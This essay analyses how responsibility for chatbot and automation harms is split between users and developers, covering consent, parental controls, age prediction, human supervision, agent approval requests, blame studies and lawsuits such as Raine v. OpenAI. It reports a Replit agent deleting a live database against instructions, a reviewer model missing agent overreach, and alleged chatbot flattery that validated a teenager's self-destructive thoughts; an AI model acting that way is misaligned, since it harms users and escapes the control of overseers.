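This obstacle is smaller for chatbots, since many people use only one or two. Reading OpenAI's six documents would take about an hour and a half if each had 3,964 words, the average for popular apps' policies in 2018. That is tedious but possible, though it would not remove the two remaining obstacles.

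Consent gives limited protection partly because separate facts can be combined. Solove originally worried that different companies would each collect something harmless and that somebody would later combine it all. A chatbot user may give all the facts to one company. Over a few months, someone might mention a town, an employer, a prescription and a quarrel with a manager. Four of the six developers offered features that carry details from one conversation to another. King and colleagues point out that conversations also reveal context that a form would not. For example, a person may disclose both that they have HIV and how they caught it.

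The other problem is that nobody can judge the risks in advance. Solove writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. He would need to question the engineers, read the company's contracts and inspect its security, then do the same for every other company. AI training makes the risks even harder to judge. Models sometimes memorise personal data and repeat it, but tracing the effect of any one conversation is practically impossible, so users cannot estimate the risk of leaving the training setting on. Deleting a conversation later may not help, because a model already trained on it may still be in use.

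### Shared chats and other people's secrets

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that conversations they had shared could appear in Google search results. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, explained that users had to select a chat to share and then tick a box to let search engines find it. Most privacy laws would regard those two deliberate steps as unusually good consent. Yet OpenAI removed the feature after a public outcry, and Stuckey admitted that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Someone who wants to show a friend a conversation about a divorce may tick the box without thinking about strangers reading it.

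Other companies asked users for less consent. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button gave users no such choice. King and colleagues found that Amazon's chatbot also let search engines index shared chats, with the user's name removed. Removing the name protects the user only if nothing else in the conversation identifies them.

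Consent fails more completely when the conversation is about somebody else. If a man pastes in his sister's messages about her miscarriage and asks how he should reply, he cannot consent for her, even if he has read all six documents and deliberately left training on. She has seen no notice and has no setting to change. The terms of use make him promise that he has the right to share what he uploads, which gives the company someone to blame but doesn't keep her messages private. Google and OpenAI, whose staff or contractors may review chats, also tell users not to enter anything personal that they would not want others to see. Her privacy then depends on her brother's discretion while he is thinking about what to write to her.

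Microsoft's approach would protect her better. The company told users that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. It was the only one of the six whose documents described doing this. The filter works whether or not her brother thinks about privacy, though a friend might still recognise her from the story.

### Murky consent

Despite these obstacles, Solove opposes letting the government decide which uses of data to allow instead of relying on consent, because people have a right to make imperfect or even foolish choices. Some people gladly exchange their data for discounts or free services. A woman with diabetes may want ChatGPT to remember her condition so that she doesn't have to explain it every time. If the law overrode every hasty or uninformed choice, people would have very few choices left.

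His solution is to treat most consent as "murky", somewhere between a real yes and no consent. Murky consent would give a company only a limited licence to use the data, and the company would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. For example, a company might add a line to its privacy notice so that it can train AI on data that people provided for another purpose. Their consent would not cover the training unless they could reasonably have expected it.

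The duties are attractive but vague. OpenAI could argue that training on conversations serves its users because they get a better chatbot. A critic could reply that each user gains almost nothing from contributing their own conversations, while the company gains a great deal from collecting everyone's. A court would have to decide whether the training is disloyal, and *Murky Consent* gives little guidance for making that decision.

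Solove also disagrees with King and colleagues about the remedy. They want companies to train on conversations only if users opt in. He worries that explicit consent makes companies bolder, and gives the example of cookie banners, where people click "accept" to get rid of the box and the website then has a record of their consent. How well an opt-in rule protects users depends largely on its design. A switch that stays off unless users find it and turn it on would keep most conversations out of training, a large benefit to people who never change their settings, but a pop-up that returned until the user gave in would fail in the same way as cookie banners.

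### Parental controls

Parental controls are privacy self-management by proxy, since a parent has to manage risks that a teenager faces. The parent also sees less of the product than the teenager does. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system for ChatGPT in which each stage depends on someone taking action.

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a mother must first know that her son uses ChatGPT and that the controls exist. She then sends him an invitation to link their accounts, which he has to accept. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, sexual or violent role-play and a few other kinds of material, and only she can turn this protection off. She has to set the other controls herself, which let her choose hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, disable its voice, memory or image features, and keep his conversations out of training. OpenAI's picture of the settings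 page shows training and memory turned on and quiet hours turned off.

If the system detects signs that her son may be thinking of harming himself, a small team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts her by email, text message and phone notification. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity. She still has to notice the message and work out what to do, and the controls don't let her read the conversation. This protects her son's privacy and perhaps makes him more willing to talk about his problems, but she may have to start a difficult conversation knowing almost nothing. He can also unlink the accounts at any time. She will be notified if he does, but she then has to persuade him to link them again.

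OpenAI acknowledges that its guardrails are "not foolproof". It also quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that advised on the parental controls, who calls them a good starting point that works best with family rules and regular conversations. But parents who have time for those rules and conversations probably have children who were already at less risk. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), however, challenges the company's assurances to parents.

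Few parents use similar controls on social media. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's, which is 2%. The *Washington Post* reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision at the end of 2022, and that less than a tenth of the supervising parents had changed any settings. Parents may worry more about chatbots, so more of them could use ChatGPT's controls, but use would have to be many times higher to reach most teenagers. Each company also has its own controls, so a father with two teenagers who each use four apps has eight sets to manage.

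Even families that use parental controls correctly depend on the software to enforce them. The Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found that some restrictions took effect late and that risky content still got through, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has changed the product since then, but it still warns that new settings may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations.

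### Age limits and age prediction

A minimum age often relies on the child's honesty, even though it appears to take the decision away from families. A child only has to type in an earlier year of birth to get around it. Anthropic bars anyone under 18 from Claude, for example, but King and colleagues found that the company did not require people to verify their age before opening an account.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a restricted version of the chatbot for teenagers, launched in August. Without waiting for a parent to act, the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Instagram's experience suggests that such system-level defaults reach far more teenagers than optional controls do. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions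 it applied to them automatically. They needed a parent's permission to loosen these, and the figure misses children who lied about their age, but it is still far higher than Snapchat's 2%.

The software estimates age from the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how old the account is. OpenAI acknowledges that the software makes mistakes, but TechRepublic gives no error rate. To see why the rate matters, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would place 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the restricted version, so a third of the people there would be adults. The other ten teenagers would still have the adult version.

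OpenAI can catch more of those ten by restricting accounts whenever it is unsure, as it said it planned to do, but it will then put more adults in the teen version by mistake. That seems the better error, because a misplaced adult loses some features while a missed teenager loses all of the protection. But the adult has to give up some privacy to correct the mistake. Users who think they have been wrongly placed in the teen version can verify their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), and AiNews' *OpenAI Balances Teen Safety, Privacy, and Age Prediction in AI* describes a plan to let them do so with an identity document. Such documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted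 them to appeal decisions about their age.

Age prediction also reduces the privacy of people it classifies correctly, because the software has to analyse everyone's habits to find the teenagers. OpenAI already has this information, so the extra intrusion may be modest, but adults cannot avoid it by being honest about their age. The default also protects teenagers only as well as the restricted version does, and OpenAI says it cannot guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

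### From privacy to safety

Solove limited his argument in *Murky Consent* to privacy because consent differs so much between contexts. Each obstacle therefore needs to be considered separately before anyone applies it to an overdose or a suicide.

Users' ignorance is as much a problem for safety as for privacy. The man with epilepsy could not have learned the right dose from a settings page. But some safety advice is simple, which privacy advice rarely is. "Ask a pharmacist before you change a dose" fits in one sentence and remains good advice whatever the company does later.

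Skewed choices may matter even more, especially with companion chatbots, because a lonely person gets comfort immediately, while dependence may take months to develop. The number of companies is a serious problem for parents, but it otherwise matters less, because one chatbot is enough to give somebody dangerous advice.

Physical harm usually doesn't have to build up, since a single wrong reply can cause it. Psychological harm is more like a loss of privacy, because it can build up over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless. But those conversations are all with one company, which can notice the pattern more easily than the user or a parent can. For example, OpenAI could have measured the heavy ChatGPT use of Bowen Wan, the engineer who died of a seizure, without asking her to change any setting.

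The difficulty of judging harms in advance applies only partly to safety. Everyone knows that an overdose can kill, whereas judging a privacy risk means imagining how some future company might use the information. But users cannot judge how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, which the developer can estimate by testing the model on thousands of similar questions. Injuries also have dates and leave medical records, while a person may never learn that they lost a job because of a leaked conversation. Regulators therefore have better evidence for setting safety standards than privacy rules, and less reason to leave safety to individual consent.

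The argument that consent respects autonomy also applies to safety, but within limits. Solove observes that shoppers may choose to buy unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food. Settings should let an adult choose a rude chatbot or a frank answer about the risks of a drug. A confident answer that gives the wrong dose is more like tainted food, because the user cannot see the error and would reject the answer if he could. Settings also give no choice to third parties, such as the cyclist whom the man with epilepsy injured.

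## What happens when users must supervise automated systems

Anyone supervising an automated system has to keep paying attention for as long as it runs, whereas a parent can set quiet hours in ChatGPT once and leave them alone. The supervisor must watch for mistakes and correct them, sometimes within seconds. Checking a chatbot's answer is easier in this respect because the answer stays on the screen.

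People are bad at supervising automated systems. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. When a machine rarely fails, its supervisor has little to do and gets little practice at handling failures. The supervisor also tends to get the hardest cases, because the machine handles the easy ones.

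### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the term for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The human protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot could not work, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although pilots must push it down to recover from a stall. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was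 doing. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the pilots got from the system. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that American certification standards encourage this emphasis on the pilots. Under those standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then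 fails to cope, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have malfunctioned.

The pilots made a basic error, and Elish accepts that they had enough time and information to recover. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. But she argues that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator, although the people who designed the controls and scheduled the repairs are human too. She does not claim that operators get the blame after every accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians could not have seen the fault.

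In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. This case is harder because the safety driver may deserve some blame and still have taken blame that belonged to others. The car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The driver was looking down, and police said that she had been streaming a television show. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. *What's my role?* (2024), which maps the responsibilities in the case, treats the driver as blameworthy for failing to watch the road. It also notes that Uber did not monitor whether she was paying attention, because the company had underestimated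 how far people relax when they trust a machine.

Pilots and test drivers get training and a salary for supervising automated systems, while someone who buys a car with driver assistance usually gets only a manual.

### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that most assumed people could oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggested they could not. People tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

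His more original argument is that an oversight rule can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. An agency might struggle to defend software that scores defendants or benefit claimants if the score alone decided the outcome, but if an official can override the score, it is only advice. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned somewhat like this in 2016, when it let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. If the advice later proves bad, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official who accepted it. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take and the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake.

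Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system. He studied governments, which can force a decision on people who never chose the software, while consumers have more freedom to avoid a product. But his demand for evidence applies easily to companies too. A company that relies on its customers to supervise a product could test whether ordinary customers can do it. Green and a co-author addressed the same warning to companies in a Slate article, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). The warning has had limited effect on American policy. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is still becoming the default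 safeguard there.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must stay ready to take over. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said of a version of it in 2015, "It's almost to the point where you can take your hands off", and added that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

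McGee admitted he was wrong to take his eyes off the road, and he settled with Angulo and the Benavides family separately. Angulo and the family also sued Tesla, arguing that the company had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive, and had misled them with its marketing, including the name Autopilot. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to a company statement in Ars Technica's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

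In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. Tesla owed only its own share of this, because Florida law divides such damages by percentage of fault:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = about $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce this amount, and the total Tesla owed came to about $243 million. The plaintiffs had earlier been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025).

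Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, Electrek reports, but its sponsor can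 reintroduce it.

The jurors took the driver's duty seriously, since they gave him two-thirds of the fault, but they did not accept that his failure excused Tesla's. That seems logically right to me, whatever the appeals court decides about the law or the amount of damages.

Drivers relax when a system works well, so a company that sells one can predict inattention as confidently as it can predict worn tyres. It can design for that inattention by monitoring drivers better or limiting where the system will run. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to any terms and were not supervising any system.

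This is only one verdict, and a jury has no formula for arriving at 33%. Marquette Law School commented that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy might not persuade juries, but few other juries may get to decide, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled with the family of a driver who died when his Model S hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

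### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent that works in someone's browser or on their computer also needs a supervisor, and OpenAI's terms make users responsible for this by requiring "oversight appropriate to the task". The agent that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in July 2025 asked for permission before steps with real consequences, such as a purchase, and required users to keep watching during some sensitive tasks, such as sending email. Anthropic's browser extension let users choose which websites Claude could work on, and asked for further approval before Claude bought or published anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command.

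An approval request spares users the worst problem drivers face, having to react quickly, because the agent stops and waits. But users can refuse only what the agent asks about. In OpenAI's tests, Operator, an earlier agent, asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8% or so, even a careful user would have had no request to refuse.

Requests that appear too often cause a different problem. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. It would be more useful to know what share of the harmful requests people approve. Still, someone who has clicked "yes" to fifty harmless requests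 has good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

In another Anthropic study, published that February, users looked less careless. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each step, they seem to have watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong, which may be a better use of their attention.

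Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or unapproved websites. It said that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. It later added a mode in which another model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, so users still need to supervise the agent. In July 2025 a rival programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Replit then began to separate live databases from test ones automatically, which also protects customers who never read permission requests.

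How much supervision a company expects from users also affects who seems responsible after a crash. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report that OpenAI helped to fund, compares two crashes from 2016. In its account, a Tesla driver was supposed to supervise his car, so it could make sense to hold him accountable. The person in a Google car was neither asked nor able to supervise it, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but it would let a developer shed responsibility just by assigning the user more supervision, which should be possible only if the user can actually provide that supervision.

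### Who gets the blame

Experiments suggest that sharing a task with a machine is risky for a person's reputation. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) summarises earlier research in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. People therefore blame a partly autonomous system less, which leaves more of the blame for the humans around it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about cars that a human and a computer drove together. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the computer.

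*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found a similar pattern in four studies with 1,801 people. When either partner could have been responsible for a morally serious mistake, participants held a human more responsible if the partner was an AI than if it was another human. This was apparently because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. They judged the same way even when they imagined themselves as the human.

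Users of agents may be blamed less than drivers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examined cases in which a human or an AI gave instructions for a hack and the other carried it out. When the instructions left moderate freedom, people mostly blamed whichever one did the hacking. The human's average blame rating was 94 and the AI's was 25 when the human did it, but the AI got more blame than the human when the AI did it. An agent that deletes a folder also carries out the act itself, so people may blame it more than the user.

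Blaming an AI is a practical problem because it can't pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accident cases, including one in which an AI system deleted business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

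About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, removing it moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of all to the company. Scaling up the remaining parties' shares would explain part of this shift. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could adjust for scaling, the victim's or user's share rose by more than scaling would explain. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, the user's rose to 45% and the victim's rose to 25%, which would reduce the victim's compensation in a real case.

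Companies can influence whom people blame by making a product seem human. In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello and colleagues had 430 people read about a home assistant's good and bad actions, with some descriptions making it seem more human than others. People blamed the assistant more when it seemed human. Those who held the AI more responsible also tended to hold its maker less responsible, a strong correlation (r = -0.68). In a separate study of 309 people, human-like language made them trust a chatbot more. Making a product seem human could therefore lead people to trust it more and blame the company less.

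The correlation alone does not show that human-like design lowers blame for the company, since people who think of machines as responsible may differ in other ways. In experiments described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw an AI as having a human-like mind blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as human-like. The danger that human-like design will reduce the company's blame is greatest where somebody has to divide the fault into percentages, as the jury did in Miami.

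### What a supervisor needs

Some tasks still need supervision by a person who knows the context. When an agent clears out a shared folder or answers email, it may lack information that a person has, for example that a dull-looking file is evidence in a court case or that the sender has just lost her husband. Green also values this kind of judgment, and objects to rules that rely on it without giving people the means to exercise it.

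A supervisor needs enough time to respond. Porter and colleagues note that drivers of automated vehicles often have too little time to take over effectively. At 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 55 metres in two seconds. An agent that waits for the user's answer avoids this problem, unless it asks so often that answering becomes a job in itself. Human reviewers of automated decisions also lack time when they have many cases and a tight schedule, a problem Green raised in the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

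Having enough time helps users little if they lack the right information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another of Elish's cases, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that they should have left running. A request to "run this command?" can leave a user just as badly informed. A list of the 340 files that the command will delete would give them something to judge.

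The supervisor also needs the authority to overrule the software. An employee has little authority if her manager complains whenever she uses it. For a consumer, authority means being able to stop the agent without losing the rest of the work, and preferably being able to undo what it has already done.

Finally, the system has to make few enough errors for a person to handle. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and each step has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step is:

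1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 39%

A user who catches half the harmful steps reduces this risk to about 22%, and one who catches nine in ten reduces it to about 5%. Few people will stay that alert through 50 steps when most of them are harmless. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.1% per step, the risk is about 5% with no supervision. But people stop looking for errors that rare, so the developer cannot then count on the user to catch the rest.

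Google's self-driving car project changed its plans because of this problem. It decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover from a car that does all the driving except in the hardest moments, and turned to cars that would not need a passenger to take over.

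## How courts and consumer law divide responsibility between users and developers

The Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault. Before an American court divides blame like this, the person suing usually has to show that the thing involved counts as a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect contributed to the harm. The company can reply that the user misused the product in a way nobody could have expected. State law governs most of this, so the rules vary by state, and judges developed nearly all of them in cases about machines, tyres and medicines.

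*Raine v. OpenAI* raises all these questions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT began as a homework assistant, came to validate their son's most self-destructive thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that it was "functioning exactly as designed". Their *First Amended Complaint* claims both strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn.

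OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, and that Section 230, a federal law, protects the company. No jury has yet decided between the two sides' claims.

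### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, applies only to products. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides, notes that classifying a chatbot as a product subjects it to a well-developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive". If a chatbot is classified as a service or as expression, the injured person usually has to prove negligence.

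Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods but not to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The court held that the book's contents were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be one, because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and it suggested that software might be too. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of an epilepsy drug resembles both the mushroom book and the chart.

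The most important ruling on chatbots so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, but she said she was not prepared to call them speech at that stage.

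Her distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply. The Raines can describe ChatGPT's memory or its missing safeguards as features of an app, but any harm those features did came through ChatGPT's sentences. The ruling also has limited authority, and a Californian judge does not have to follow it. Conway was applying Florida law and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial or an appeal could test her reasoning.

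### Was a safer design available?

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under its 1998 summary, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Such a defect affects every copy of the product, unlike a factory error that leaves a single bottle cracked.

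California offers two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way would help the Raines because they don't have OpenAI's test results or engineers.

The family alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocks users who seek copyrighted material, and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. This is their best argument for a safer design because, if the allegation is true, the alternative already existed and was affordable.

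OpenAI can fairly reply that the two tasks differ. Wrongly refusing to print a song lyric does little damage, but breaking off a conversation with a distressed person in the middle of the night may leave them with nobody to talk to. A filter that does this will also cut off novelists, nurses and people mourning a relative. The company has good reason to ask for all the conversations to be weighed together, because a jury sees one death and doesn't hear from the people whom a conversation helped. But this argument only counts against a crude filter that ends the conversation, and OpenAI would still have to explain why it could not refuse the dangerous information and keep talking, or bring in a human being.

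The plaintiffs in seven related suits describe the defect more broadly. They say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that made users psychologically dependent, and they blame its store of intimate details about each user, its human mannerisms, its flattery, its tendency to prolong conversations and its availability at any hour. They made these claims in the petition that led to *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court order that joined their suits to the Raines'. Flattering a delusional person looks easier to prove as a defect than being available at night, because a developer could obviously make the model flatter less, while people use chatbots largely because they are always available.

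OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Federal courts generally keep juries from hearing about improvements a company made after an injury, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. California's courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could therefore use the controls to argue that a safer product had been possible, though they would still have to show that the controls would have protected Adam.

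### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Warnings once gave sellers more protection under American law. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and treated a product as free of defects if it was safe when they followed it. Under that rule, a developer's warning to "Check important info" might have been close to a complete defence.

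The 1998 summary rejected this. If a company can reasonably remove a risk by design, it generally has to do so, and may not leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it instead. The institute reasoned that warnings may not reach people, who may not be paying attention or may have too little motive to comply. That fits what researchers have since found about chatbot users. Companies would also have little reason to pay for a better design if a warning were enough.

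The Texas Supreme Court applied the new rule in the same year. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded. He was doing this despite a warning label on the tyre that prohibited it and showed a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld his compensation because other manufacturers were using a stronger tyre design that would have reduced the danger.

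Warnings still matter under this rule because some risks cannot be removed by design. A kitchen knife that cuts meat can also cut fingers, and many medicines have side effects that a leaflet can only describe. No developer can yet build a chatbot that is always right, so a warning may be all the law requires for an occasional wrong date in an essay. But a warning is a poor excuse for giving a dose to a user who asks about halving an epilepsy drug, when the software could withhold it.

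*Failure to warn* is a separate claim. A company is liable under it if it did not tell users about a risk that it knew or could have known about and that they could not be expected to recognise. The notice in ChatGPT warns that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but few parents would take that to mean what the Raines allege, that the product drew their son in and agreed with him when he was at his worst. To win on this claim, the Raines must also show that a proper warning would have mattered, for example by convincing a jury that they would have watched more closely what he was doing.

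OpenAI's strongest fact on warnings is that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help in a hundred or more messages. This deserves weight, because a company that never mentioned help would be in a far worse position. But the messages concerned his condition, not the product, and they may hurt OpenAI on design. If ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, it could detect the danger, and a jury may wonder why it only repeated the same advice.

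### Which misuse should a company expect?

*Foreseeable misuse* is use that breaks the instructions in a way the maker could have expected, and a company has to design for it within reason. People stand on chairs, so the seat should bear a standing adult's weight. The institute's contrasting example is a student who climbs the bars on a chair's back to reach a bookshelf, which the manufacturer need not plan for. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser misuse can only reduce the damages.

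OpenAI pointed out that its terms require users under 18 to have parental permission, and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. This is a weak argument in contract law, because California lets minors cancel most contracts they make, and lets the family cancel if the minor dies. The terms are more useful to the company as evidence that it had set rules and that Adam broke them.

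But a written prohibition can also show that the company foresaw the problem. OpenAI probably would not forbid people to use ChatGPT for self-harm unless it thought some might. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company may have known less when Adam died in April, before the estimate came out, but the estimate makes it difficult to describe such conversations as extraordinary.

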